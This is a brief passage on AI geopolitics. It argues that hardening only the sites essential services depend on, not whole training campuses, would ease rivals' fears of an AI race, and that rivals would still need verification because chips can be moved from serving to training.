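Protecting model weights from theft does not require hardening a training campus against bombing. If a government hardened only the sites that essential services depend on, a rival would have less reason to fear that the government was protecting its training sites in order to race ahead in AI. The rival would still need evidence of what each site was doing, because an operator can switch many chips from serving models to training them.
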